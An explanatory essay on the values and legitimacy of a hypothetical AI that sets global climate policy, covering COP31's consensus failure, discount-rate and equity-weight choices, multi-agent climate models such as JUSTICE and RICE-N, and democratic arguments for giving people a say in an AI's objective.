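# Whose values an AI governing global climate risk should encode, and who gets a say in choosing them

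## What it would mean for an AI to govern climate risk

Climate risk policy is the set of decisions governments make to try to limit global warming and deal with the harm it causes. The main choices are how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions, who pays for the cuts and the damage, which places and livelihoods to protect, and who moves when protection fails or costs too much. States make most of these choices today, some jointly and many alone. A climate-governing AI would be a single system whose outputs set climate policy for the whole world. No such system exists. Its makers would have to build somebody's answers to these choices into it. A family can leave a town with a bad flood plan, but people who disliked the AI's policy could not move anywhere it didn't apply.

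### How states decide now

Nearly 200 countries negotiate under a treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), and meet each year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). They decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no country objects. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country writes its own climate plan, and no conference can impose an emissions cut on a country. At the conferences, countries negotiate shared goals, funding and the rules for those plans.

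COP31, which met in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, illustrates the drawback of requiring consensus. According to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), negotiators ran almost 50 hours over time and still failed to adopt either of two "cover decisions", the texts meant to give the summit overall political direction. The last draft acknowledged that temperatures would overshoot the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal. It did not mention fossil fuels, and the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected.

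Observers disagree about who was to blame for the collapse of the "Antalya pact" at COP31. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which had threatened to walk out, and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its faults. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a small group of countries blocked any language on fossil fuels, and a majority then refused a text without it. Neither account is neutral, since Chatterjee and Kung write for Third World Network, a campaign network, and the other account comes from an EU institution.

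Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* lists other decisions that did pass, on finance, adaptation and carbon markets. But governments left it largely unsettled who pays. The UN fund for climate loss and damage had received 176 requests, worth $2.8 billion, from 119 developing countries. A year earlier governments had promised to triple the money for adaptation by 2035, but Mail & Guardian reported that in Antalya they could not agree on the baseline. They also failed to agree on an agenda item about how the convention makes decisions. Chatterjee and Kung explain that, under the draft rules of procedure, the item moves to the next session. European Parliament Research noted growing calls to reform the consensus approach, and an AI system that always returns an answer might look attractive by comparison.

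The science reaches these talks through another body that works by consensus, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Between 2015 and 2023, more than 700 selected authors and thousands of reviewers produced its sixth assessment from tens of thousands of articles. Governments, together with some of the authors, then approve a Summary for Policymakers. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments that have agreed to a summary through this slow process do not usually dispute its account of climate change when they negotiate. An AI might well draft a summary faster, and perhaps better, but no government would have agreed to it, and that agreement is a large part of the summary's purpose.

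### Adviser, delegate, ruler

"Letting an AI govern" can mean giving it any of three levels of authority, which differ mainly in who has the last word. An *adviser* produces forecasts, options or recommendations, and people decide. A *delegate* decides by itself within a mandate, meaning goals and limits that someone else sets and can change. A *ruler* makes decisions that nobody can overrule.

An AI system for a city's tidal barrier could act as an adviser, a delegate or a ruler. As an adviser, it recommends that the harbour master close the barrier tonight. As a delegate, it closes the barrier whenever the forecast water level passes a limit set by the city council, and the council can reopen the barrier or change the limit. If the council can no longer do either, the system is a ruler. This can happen even if the council keeps the legal power to overrule the system, because it can't use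 that power in practice if doing so would flood the city.

How much authority an AI has is separate from how much it covers. A device that runs one flood barrier may be a delegate, while a model that compares policies for the whole world may be only an adviser. An AI that governs climate risk would have to be a delegate or a ruler, because its outputs would set policy. An adviser would in effect govern only if governments routinely adopted its advice.

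### What AI does in climate governance today

Almost all the AI now used in climate work is advisory, meaning that a person reads its output and decides whether to act on it. According to UA.News' *Turkey launches AI climate initiative in Antalya*, AI already improves weather forecasts, monitors industrial emissions and helps to run renewable power. *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance* (Machen and Pearce, 2025) collects examples closer to policy. Tokyo's metropolitan government uses ChatGPT to sort evidence and voters' concerns and to draft text. Planners in Singapore use similar software on urban designs, and a partnership on water and security uses AI to forecast conflicts over water twelve months ahead. ChatClimate answers questions about IPCC reports.

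At COP31 the advice came closer to the negotiations themselves. The Irish Times described an app designed to assess countries' submissions, analyse how strong their language was and group them by areas of agreement. The newspaper worried that unknown designers with unknown politics might nudge countries into alliances. It also reported that AI detectors disagreed about the summit's first draft cover decision. One rated the text 87 per cent machine-written, another rated it 23 per cent, and two attributed it to humans. Results that far apart are no evidence of who wrote the draft, and they suggest that a delegation could not have used these detectors to find out.

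Any delegates that exist do engineering work. Software that balances an electricity grid is a delegate in a small way when it acts within its operator's limits without approval for each step. None of these systems sets a temperature goal, an emissions target or a country's share of the costs.

International policy on AI and climate has so far dealt mostly with issues other than AI governing climate risk. On 16 November 2026, the Turkish presidency of COP31 and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital agency, launched the Antalya AI Pledge. Its objectives are "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and "create no new obligations", according to The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026). The pledge covers sustainable infrastructure, responsible design and procurement, reporting of environmental impacts, and support for climate uses of AI in poorer countries.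 By early December, 11 governments had signed, including Brazil, Germany and South Korea but not the United States or China, according to Discover Magazine's *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI* (2026). Evan Tachovsky of the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, said in a statement that the direction was right but the accountability mechanisms were missing.

None of the four areas in the Antalya AI Pledge, launched at COP31, covers which decisions a government may hand to an AI. In separate guidance launched at the same summit, a UN-backed initiative comes a little closer to addressing this by asking governments to keep human oversight in climate services, early warnings and public communication, according to Head Topics' *COP31 Launches Antalya AI Pledge and Global Guidance on AI Transparency*.

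### What an objective is

Any system that makes recommendations or decisions needs an *objective*, which is the quantity or quantities its builders set it to maximize or minimize.

Suppose a river town can afford one flood wall, and a flood will ruin whichever bank has no wall. The north bank has 40 houses, worth $20 million in total, and 100 residents. The south bank has 150 houses, worth $12 million in total, and 500 residents. An AI told to minimize property losses would recommend protecting the north bank, because that leaves $12 million exposed instead of $20 million. With the same flood forecast and equally good software, an AI told to minimize the number of people who lose their homes would recommend protecting the south bank.

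Now give the system both quantities as a list. It can no longer pick a winner, because each wall is *Pareto-optimal*: no available alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. To get a single answer, somebody has to say how much money one displaced person counts for. Call that amount *w*. The losses are then

- wall in the north: $12 million + 500*w*
- wall in the south: $20 million + 100*w*

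and they are equal when *w* is $20,000. Above that figure the south bank gets the wall, and below it the north bank does. No flood data will tell the town what *w* ought to be. It is a value parameter, a number that expresses a moral judgement, and an objective for the world's climate contains many of them.

An AI adviser can show the council both walls and the figure at which the answer changes. An AI delegate needs a value for *w* before it starts, and if the council doesn't think to set one, whoever wrote the software will. If the AI ruled, the town would have to live with that value permanently, or with whatever the system later replaced it with.

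### Representation and accountability

Machen and Pearce argue that AI can do harm well before anyone gives it the power to decide. Their first concern is that it narrows the options. Developers offer to calculate Pareto-optimal policies to resolve conflicting goals, but where people disagree about values, there are often many policies with different winners and losers and no single best one. In the river town, this objection is much weaker against a system that shows the council both than against one that recommends one wall and hides *w* in its code.

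They expect the narrowing to happen in three ways. Systems need machine-readable data, so farming software that optimises carbon and yield may push out inherited knowledge of the land that served the wider ecosystem. The weights inside a model are political, yet the public rarely sees or debates them. Finally, new systems inherit the faults of old ones. Integrated assessment models, which combine the economy and the climate to compare policies, already help shape decisions about where to adapt and which places to abandon. Critics have found that such modelling treats flood hazard unevenly along lines of vulnerability and race.

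They argue that representation suffers too, and say they have seen influence shift from atmospheric physicists and field ecologists to statisticians and software engineers when models enter policy. More AI would further concentrate that influence in a modelling community that is mostly white, western and male, and in private firms in the United States and China. Letting citizens question a chatbot about IPCC reports does not make up for this, because asking about a decision does not give them a part in making it.

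Machen and Pearce argue that accountability is harder to secure when AI shapes everyday administration than under emergency powers, because responsibility is spread across developers, data suppliers and officials, and the arrangement has no end date. Some writers fear that talk of a climate emergency will license an authoritarian green state, but Machen and Pearce reply that emergency powers at least have an identifiable holder and are supposed to end.

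The article is a perspective piece that anticipates problems, mostly from the record of AI in other fields. It does not measure any case in which AI has narrowed a climate decision. One of its clearer examples comes from education. In 2020, after the pandemic cancelled exams, a predictive model calculated British pupils' A-level grades. Students protested, and the government reversed course. This supports the warning about unaccountable calculation, but the model was a delegate whose decisions ministers could still overturn. People under an AI ruler would lack that recourse.

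Buck and colleagues imagine a different danger, in which people come to trust AI summaries more than human ones and groups with an agenda produce "shadow" versions of the IPCC's reports. Readers then choose the version they like, which leaves no agreed account of the climate to negotiate from. Both outcomes seem possible, and which is more likely probably depends on whether governments all use one system or many.

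Climate governance can narrow its options without AI, as it did in Antalya, where negotiators bargained behind closed doors over a text that had dropped any mention of fossil fuels. Machen and Pearce grant that climate governance already has trouble with transparency, participation and accountability, but they claim that overzealous use of AI makes these problems worse. The role they propose for AI is close to that of an adviser. They would keep it as one source of knowledge among many, put its findings through expert and public debate, open the values built into it to deliberation, and protect knowledge that is hard to quantify.

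### Four pictures of 2045

According to OwnYourAI's summary, *Four visions on the future of global governance, AI, and climate change*, an article in *AI & Society*, describes four scenarios for 2045. Each combines a form of global order with a path for emissions and a path for AI. The emissions paths use the IPCC's labels, which range from RCP 2.6 (warming stays below 2°C) to RCP 8.5 (warming exceeds 4°C).

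| Global order in 2045 | Emissions | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Markets and powerful firms dominate | High (RCP 8.5) | Unrestricted acceleration |
| Loose cooperation on shared norms | Medium (about RCP 4.5–6.0) | Restraint |
| Formal cooperation through treaties and institutions | Medium (about RCP 4.5–6.0) | Rapid acceleration |
| World state | Low (RCP 2.6) | Controlled, intensive use |

In the story for the first row, a security corporation named Neos uses AI to run huge geoengineering projects and sells places in enclosed, climate-controlled biospheres. Paying citizens get a stable climate, while other regions get a more volatile one. In the world-state story, an elected global body decides which AI projects deserve priority, and its systems model the Earth and support an international carbon capture programme.

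The article aims to widen the imagination and makes no forecast, so its table is not evidence that a world state would reduce emissions. The scenarios cover only four of the 48 possible combinations of the settings in its columns. Still, the two stories are useful to compare. Both worlds use AI heavily and neither is ruled by a machine, but the AI serves the purposes of the firm's customers in one and of the whole electorate in the other.

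### Three questions for whoever writes the objective

An elected world body that wanted its AI to serve everyone would still have to translate that aim into an objective for the AI. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides that job into three questions: who or what has views or interests that count (*standing*), how to find out what they think or value (*measurement*), and how to combine their views into one decision or objective (*aggregation*).

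Baum argues that designers cannot avoid these choices by letting the machine work out what humanity wants. The people in a decision process can change who is included, but only under the rules it started with. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. The river town would have the same problem if it told its system to learn *w* from a survey. Somebody has to decide whom to ask, and if they list only property owners, the tenants on the south bank cannot use the survey to get themselves added.

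## The moral choices inside a climate objective

The river town's objective had one value parameter, *w*, the amount of money that one displaced person counted for. An objective for the world's climate needs many more. Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents losses over centuries, including deaths, in countries with very different incomes. To compare policies, a system needs a number for how much a later loss counts relative to an earlier one, another for how much a poor person's dollar counts relative to a rich person's, and a price for things that nobody sells. Leaving a number out is still a choice, because a model with no discount rate treats a loss in 2300 as equal to the same loss today, and a model with no income weights treats a subsistence farmer's dollar as equal to a banker's.

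A temperature target still involves moral choices, even though an AI told to hold warming below 2°C at the lowest cost needs no estimate of climate damage. Whoever chooses 2°C over 1.5°C accepts the losses that come with the extra half degree. Minimising cost also requires a discount rate to compare early emissions cuts with late ones, and it favours cuts wherever they are cheapest, regardless of who has to live with them.

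### The Ramsey rule

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a model marks down future gains and losses against present ones. Economists usually build it from the Ramsey rule, which goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

On the left, *r* is the yearly return on safe investments. The right-hand side is the rate at which a society should mark down future consumption, given its values and its prospects. The rule holds when a society saves exactly as much as it should. Its terms are:

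- δ (delta), the rate of pure time preference, which marks down future welfare only because it comes later. At zero, equal welfare counts equally whenever it occurs.
- g, the yearly growth in consumption per person, which is a forecast.
- η (eta), which measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them at η = 1 and a quarter as much at η = 2.

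*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard set-up, in which a planner adds up welfare over all future years and multiplies the welfare of year *t* by e^(−δt). A person who consumes *C* has welfare C^(1−η)/(1−η), or the logarithm of *C* when η is 1, so an extra dollar adds C^(−η). If consumption grows at rate *g*, an extra dollar in year *t* adds only e^(−ηgt) times as much welfare as an extra dollar today. Multiplying the two factors gives e^(−(δ+ηg)t), so the planner discounts future dollars at the rate δ + ηg.

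The product ηg, called the *wealth effect*, lowers the value of future dollars because the people receiving them will probably be richer than people today. If climate damage made them poorer instead, *g* would be negative and the wealth effect would raise the value of preventing their losses.

### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers is between Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. Stern led a review of climate economics for the British government. Nordhaus, an American economist, built DICE, the model from which many integrated assessment models derive.

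| | δ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | about $4,700 |

The last column shows the present value of $1 million in damage 100 years from now, discounted at 1.4% a year using Stern's numbers and 5.5% using Nordhaus's. Preventing that damage is worth paying up to $249,000 today by Stern's numbers, but only up to $4,700 by Nordhaus's.

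Pure time preference explains only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, or about a third. The other 2.7 points come from the wealth effect, which depends on both a moral judgement about inequality and a forecast of growth. Drupp and colleagues give Nordhaus's long-term rate as 4.5%, which is what the formula yields if growth averages 1.5% instead of 2%. With the same moral judgements, the damage is then worth about $12,300 today, more than two and a half times its value at 2% growth.

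*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes the discount rate as a choice that researchers make, and uses the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus as its example. Stern used a low rate and concluded that governments should cut emissions aggressively and fast, while Nordhaus used a high one and recommended moderate, slow action. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) confirms that a higher rate generally leads to a weaker policy, but finds that the rate may make little difference when expected damage is severe, because the best policy is already to cut emissions about as fast as is feasible in the model.

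### Taking the rate from markets or from ethics

Nordhaus's approach starts from the returns people actually earn on their investments. At 5.5% a year, $4,700 invested today would grow to about $1 million in a century. A government that spent $50,000 today to prevent $1 million of damage a century from now would therefore leave future people worse off than if it had invested the money, which would have grown to more than $10 million.

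There is also a political argument for using market rates. They come from the decisions of millions of savers and borrowers, and an economist who overrides them replaces them with a personal moral view. Drupp and colleagues recall Nordhaus's jibe that such economists are "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". That criticism would apply with more force to the makers of a climate-governing AI, who would be choosing the rate for everybody.

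The investment argument, however, works only if somebody makes the investment and passes on the proceeds. If governments neither prevent a flood in 2126 nor save for its victims, those victims bear the loss, even if earlier investment could have compensated them. They also take no part in today's markets, so market rates do not reflect their preferences.

There is also no single market rate to copy. *Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics* (2018) reports that rates of 7–9% are common in capital investment decisions, while analysts who treat the rate as a question of fairness between generations commonly use 1–3%, and some argue for zero. At 7%, the $1 million of damage is worth about $1,150 today. The US Environmental Protection Agency has used the return on relatively safe assets, such as government bonds, as a guide.

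Even a perfectly measured return would not determine δ and η. A return of 5.5% with 2% growth fits Nordhaus's δ of 1.5% and η of 2, but it fits a δ of 3.5% and an η of 1 equally well. Both pairs discount the future at the same rate, but the first gives far more weight to the losses of people who are poor today.

Those who choose the rate on ethical grounds, as Stern did, usually argue that a person's date of birth is no better a reason for ignoring their suffering than their place of birth. Ramsey thought it indefensible to discount welfare merely because it comes later. Welfare a century from now counts less than a quarter as much as welfare today at δ = 1.5%, and about 90% as much at Stern's 0.1%. Stern set δ above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive.

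One reply is that people may, and sometimes should, care more about those close to them. This may justify parents in favouring their children, and perhaps a government in favouring its living citizens. The argument is harder to apply to a system meant to serve the whole world, though the people who have to fund that system are all alive now.

A more technical objection, which I find weighty against Stern's particular numbers, concerns saving.

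In a simple economy where capital always earns a return r of 4%, people ought to save a share (r − δ)/(ηr) of their income, where δ is the rate at which future welfare is discounted and η measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. Stern's δ and η put that share at 97.5%, so people today would live on a fortieth of their income for the sake of richer descendants. Raising η to 2 halves the share, which is still far above what most countries save, and raises the discount rate to 2.7% under Stern's growth forecast. Someone who counts all generations equally could therefore still arrive at a discount rate well above Stern's 1.4%.

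### What economists and philosophers recommend

In an early survey, the economist Martin Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists what interest rate to use for climate projects. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%, but he didn't ask for their reasons. Drupp and colleagues came closer to doing so. They told more than 200 academics who had published on discounting to imagine advising an intergovernmental organization, and asked them for each component of the rate as well as the rate itself.

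The median recommended discount rate was 2% and the mean 2.3%, with individual answers between 0 and 10%. More than three-quarters of respondents found 2% acceptable, and 92% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%. That range is narrower than the one in the old dispute, but the present value of the $1 million of damage still varies from about $52,000 at 3% to $370,000 at 1%.

The experts agreed less about the reasons. Zero was the most common answer for δ, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%, so the survey did not support the IPCC's report of a broad consensus on zero or nearly zero. Most respondents recommended a rate that differed from the one their own answers implied under the simple Ramsey rule. They wanted to allow for uncertainty, the changing value of goods that have no market, or sustainability, and some wanted a more participatory way to decide. Most thought both ethics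 and market returns should inform the rate, with more weight on ethics.

Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put similar questions to philosophers and again found strong support for 2%. When they ran both groups' views through a recent version of DICE, the resulting policies were in line with the UN's climate targets. The philosophers' figure rests on only about 15 answers, though. According to the University of Copenhagen (2023), the researchers could identify only 46 relevant philosophers in the world, 29 of whom replied, and almost half of those gave no discount rate.

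Some of the blanks may come from philosophers who reject discounting as a way to settle duties to the future and so have no number to give. Nesje and colleagues warn that the agreement on 2% hides important differences about how to bring ethics into climate policy. In the University of Exeter's *Philosophy aligns with economics on how to value future generations*, their co-author Ben Groom argues that philosophers can offer ethical checks on the models, or different procedures altogether. He says these contributions will go unheard if economists keep dominating the debate.

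Researchers can also start from the public's preferences. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) uses the time and risk preferences of 79,272 survey respondents to calculate a separate social cost of carbon for each person. The social cost of carbon is the damage in dollars from one more tonne of emissions, and US administrations have repeatedly changed their estimate of it. The sample is far larger than any panel of experts, but how patient people are with their own money may not reflect what they think they owe to strangers in 2126.

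*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) argues against settling on any single rate. It keeps a range of rates and looks for the policy with the smallest maximum *regret*, meaning the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved at the same rate. With invented net benefits, in trillions of dollars:

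| Policy | Benefit at a low rate | Benefit at a high rate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast cuts | 100 | −30 | 40 |
| Moderate cuts | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Slow cuts | 20 | 10 | 80 |

The rule selects moderate cuts because they are never more than 20 behind the best choice. An AI could apply it without anyone having to declare Stern or Nordhaus right. Somebody still has to decide which discount rates belong in the range, and the highest and lowest rates largely determine the result. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026), which looks back on this research, acknowledges another limitation, which is that the research measured social welfare by discounted gross world product and so took no account of who receives the money.

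### Whose dollar counts for more

The number η also sets the relative weight of losses to people who are alive at the same time. An extra dollar adds C^(−η) to the welfare of a person who consumes C dollars a year. If one person consumes $2,000 a year and another $50,000, a dollar lost by the first therefore counts (50,000/2,000)^η times as much as a dollar lost by the second. This multiplier, called an *equity weight*, is 25 at η = 1 and 625 at η = 2.

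Suppose a policy costs the richer person $100 and spares the poorer one a $10 loss. The policy loses $90 in plain dollars. But at η = 1, the $10 counts as much as $250 would to the richer person, so the policy is worth having.

A high η thus weakens the case for fast emissions cuts, since future people will probably be richer, but strengthens it where the damage falls on people who are poor now. If a modeller uses Nordhaus's η of 2 for both comparisons, it implies the weight of 625.

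Modellers can avoid that result with *Negishi weights*, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. They multiply each person's or region's welfare by C^η before adding it up, so an extra dollar counts for C^η × C^(−η) = 1 for everybody. In the example with η = 2, dollars count equally because the richer person's welfare counts 625 times as much as the poorer person's.

Modelers use Negishi weights for a practical reason. In a model that maximizes world welfare without them, moving money from rich countries to poor ones does more good than almost any climate policy. The weights remove the gain from such transfers, so the model preserves the existing distribution of income and deals only with carbon. Their defenders can say that governments have never agreed to redistribute on that scale, and that a climate model shouldn't assume they will.

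But the same weights apply to climate damage, where they are hard to defend. A policy that costs a poor region $1 billion and earns a rich one $1.1 billion counts as an improvement, even if the rich region pays no compensation. The weights are also inconsistent, because they reduce the value of future people's dollars on the grounds that those people will be rich, but don't do the same for people who are rich today.

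### Deaths and catastrophes

Economists usually price deaths by asking what people would pay to avoid a small risk. If the person consuming $50,000 would pay $500 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the implied price of a death is $5 million. If the person consuming $2,000 would pay the same share, $20, the price is $200,000. A model that adds up these dollars counts one death in the richer group as much as 25 in the poorer one. Equity weights at η = 1 make the two deaths count equally, and at η = 2 the poorer person's death counts 25 times as much as the richer person's. A builder could instead give every death the same price, but would still have to choose that price.

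Discounting applies to deaths as well. If the price put on a death stays fixed over time, one death today counts as much as about 211 deaths a century from now at Nordhaus's 5.5% discount rate, and about four at Stern's 1.4%.

Catastrophes can change the discount rate itself. Drupp and colleagues give a version of the formula in which, each year, there is a chance *p* of losing a share λ of all income. Leaving out ordinary fluctuations in growth, it reads:

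rate = δ − ln[p(1 − λ)^(−η) + (1 − p)e^(−ηg)]

With Nordhaus's values and a 1% yearly chance of losing half of all income, the rate falls from 5.5% to about 2.4%. The $1 million of damage is then worth more than $90,000 today. Safe gains are more valuable when the people who receive them may be much poorer than expected. But as λ approaches 1, the first term in the brackets grows without limit, and even a tiny chance of losing everything dominates the calculation. Modellers have to cap the loss somewhere, and they can't work out where from the record of past disasters.

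### JUSTICE and its 22 policies

A system can put off some of these choices by keeping several goals separate, as the river town's adviser did when it showed the council both walls. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) tried this at world scale with a model named JUSTICE. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software agents try actions, receive a numerical score called a *reward*, and adjust their behaviour to raise that score.

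JUSTICE has 12 agents, one for each large region of the world. In every simulated year from 2015 to 2300, each agent chooses what share of its region's emissions to cut and what share of income to save, both in steps of 10%. The agents have two goals: a low global temperature and high world economic output after subtracting climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions. They all receive the same reward, so an agent gains nothing by making its own region richer at the world's expense.

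The researchers drew 100 pairs of weights for the two goals, trained the agents on each pair, and repeated this with ten random starting points. They kept the 22 policies that no other policy beat on both goals. Each pair of weights in effect sets a dollar price for a degree of warming, much as *w* set one for a displaced person.

The 22 policies are Pareto-optimal among those the training found, but better or different ones may exist. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the set as an approximation of the true frontier. Weighted sums also miss some compromises. If three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two goals, none beats another on both. The weighted average of (4, 4) is always 4, while at least one of the other two averages 5 or more whatever the weights. The search therefore never selects (4, 4), even though a divided council might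 well prefer it.

Biswas and colleagues look closely at three of the 22 policies, which they label Climate, Economic and Compromise. Warming is lowest under the Climate policy and highest under the Economic policy. Under the Compromise policy, it passes 2°C by the end of the 2100s and reaches about 3.5°C by 2300. Output is initially lowest under the Climate policy, but growth recovers after 2150 because there is less damage.

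The researchers compare these policies with one from RICE50+, an established model that maximizes a single measure of welfare. The Compromise does slightly better on both goals, averaged over the whole period. This is weak evidence that the Compromise is the better policy, because the two models simulate the climate differently and RICE50+ projects much lower long-run temperatures. Both models also assume that emissions cuts began in 2015, and the researchers accept that cuts as drastic as those in JUSTICE are infeasible.

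The equity measure is a Gini index of emissions, which is 0 when all regions emit the same amount and approaches 1 when one region emits nearly everything. The Compromise policy had the lowest average inequality. The Climate policy tended to have the highest of the three, possibly because developing regions had to limit emissions while they still needed to grow. In RICE50+, inequality rose sharply to about 0.5 by 2100.

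Equal emissions are a crude measure of fairness. The index counts each region once, whatever its population, so it treats a region of 100 million people and one of a billion as equal if their total emissions match, even though emissions per person are ten times higher in the first. It also leaves out who suffers the damage and who pays for the cuts. JUSTICE has no explicit equity goal, so the Compromise's lower inequality was a by-product of pursuing temperature and output, and nothing in the reward would have stopped the agents from letting inequality rise.

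### RICE-N and simulated bargaining

The shared reward in JUSTICE leaves out the conflict that stalled the talks in Antalya. That conflict remains in RICE-N, a related model, because each region's agent learns to raise the welfare of its own consumers. The regions negotiate before they act. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses RICE-N to compare two sets of negotiating rules with no negotiation.

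Under *Bilateral Negotiation*, as Rawat explains, each region proposes to every other region a cut it will make and a cut it wants in return. A region that accepts several deals must meet the most demanding one, so if it has agreed to cut 30% in one deal and 50% in another, it must cut 50%.

The second set, *Basic Club*, came from a competition entry by a team named Below Sea Level. *AI4GCC* (2023), the team's account, describes states meeting every five years to propose a target for cuts, which others accept or reject. Those who accept form a club with a common minimum. Outsiders pay a tariff on their exports to the club, and the tariff rises with their shortfall.

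Zhang and colleagues found that both protocols significantly reduced warming with a small loss of production, and spread the cost of emissions cuts more equally than when there was no negotiation. Rawat adds that the club remained stable in the configurations they tested. He also reports their warning that a uniform border tariff can act as a carbon tax on developing regions unless money or technology flows back to them.

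In RICE-N, agreements limit what a region can do afterwards, so regions cannot break their promises. Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, tested what happens when promises can be broken. Four identical simulated countries made two-way deals about methane, with or without a fine for falling short.

Without a fine, the deals did little. The countries' combined score ranged from −89.5 to −88.2 over three runs, worse than the −87.1 they would have scored if they had all made the same fixed effort. A small fine raised the score to between −85.9 and −85.1 and lowered peak warming from about 1.55°C to 1.48°C, though countries still broke some promises. A medium fine ended the violations. With a large fine, countries avoided violations by promising smaller cuts. The average cut they accepted was at most 0.32 on a scale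 from 0 to 1, compared with as much as 0.83 with the medium fine.

Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept, and because its four countries are identical, it can't show how rich and poor countries would bargain. But it suggests that the good results for bilateral deals in RICE-N depend on enforcement, which the Paris Agreement lacks.

Bargaining power acts as a set of moral weights when regions negotiate, even though each region pursues its own interest and nobody has to set an η for the world. In a club with tariffs, a region with a large market can harm outsiders more than a small island state can, and a policy based on the simulated deal would preserve that advantage.

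### Who picks the policy, and who picked the goals

Biswas and colleagues recommend none of the 22 policies. They offer JUSTICE as a tool negotiators could use to compare and debate them. That suits an AI that only advises, but an AI with delegated authority needs a single policy, and whoever chooses it also chooses how much output the world should give up to avoid a given amount of warming.

The researchers had already made some choices of this kind. For their Climate policy, they chose a slightly warmer option over the coolest of the 22 because it produced substantially more output. Many people would agree with that choice, but a low-lying island state might not.

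Their choice of goals matters more. World output adds up dollars across regions without equity weights, so a billion dollars lost in a poor region and a billion gained in a rich one cancel out, as they do under Negishi weights. If a policy spared the poorest regions most of their losses but was slightly worse than the Compromise on both temperature and output, JUSTICE would discard it before any negotiator saw it. The policy could have stayed on the list if protecting the poorest regions had been a third goal.

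Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that fair policy design needs explicit equity goals, based on regional damage and the cost of emissions cuts, and smaller regions that better represent small nations. Their code is open, so a government with its own modellers could add an equity goal, but one without modellers would have to persuade someone else to do it.

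## What could give such a system the right to decide

Suppose a team of modellers added the equity goal that JUSTICE lacks, chose defensible values for δ and η, and found a climate policy that most economists and philosophers admired. The team would still have no right to impose it on anyone. Political philosophers call the right to make and enforce decisions for people *legitimacy*.

### Legitimacy, justice, competence and acceptance

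Legitimacy is easy to confuse with justice, competence and public acceptance. A policy is just if it treats people fairly, and a decision-maker is competent if its policies achieve their aims. A decision has public acceptance if people go along with it.

A carbon tax could work as intended, have public support and still be illegitimate. Imagine that a foreign research institute breaks into a country's tax software and installs an AI that charges $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide and returns the revenue to residents in equal shares. People who emit less than the average come out ahead, and people who emit more lose money. Emissions fall as forecast, and after a year most people tell pollsters they would keep the tax. The institute still had no right to impose it. If parliament then adopted the tax, it would become legitimate from that day, even if the rates stayed the same.

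Parliament might instead replace it with a levy that exempts aviation, takes most from the rural poor and hardly lowers emissions. That levy would be unjust and probably unpopular, but a fairly elected parliament would have the right to pass it.

Some research on algorithms in government also separates performance from legitimacy. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study of health spending in Thailand, reports that algorithms can outperform traditional ways of dividing resources, but that rule by algorithm also needs accountability, participation and a way to contest decisions to be legitimate. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, lists public justification and fair outcomes as separate demands on AI in important social roles.

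Acceptance can be an especially misleading sign that a system has the right to decide. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* cites a Polish system that recommends how to allocate resources to maximise employment. Clerks are supposed to review its recommendations but question fewer than 1% of them. The recommendations may be excellent, or the clerks may be too busy to check them. Either way, the lack of objections doesn't give the system a right to decide.

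### The democratic argument

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the main philosophical argument for giving people a say in an AI's values. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Seth Baum who wrote about standing, measurement and aggregation.) Their examples are mostly everyday software such as shopping assistants. Applied to a climate-governing AI, the argument has five premises:

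1. The system can coerce people.
2. Coercing people is wrong unless something justifies it.
3. Reasonable people disagree so deeply about morality that no moral theory can supply the justification.
4. A say for the people whom the system coerces can supply it.
5. Rule by experts cannot.

So the people the system would coerce should have a say in its objective. Steingrüber and Baum consider this the most promising argument for the democratic side, but they think every step needs more defence than it usually gets.

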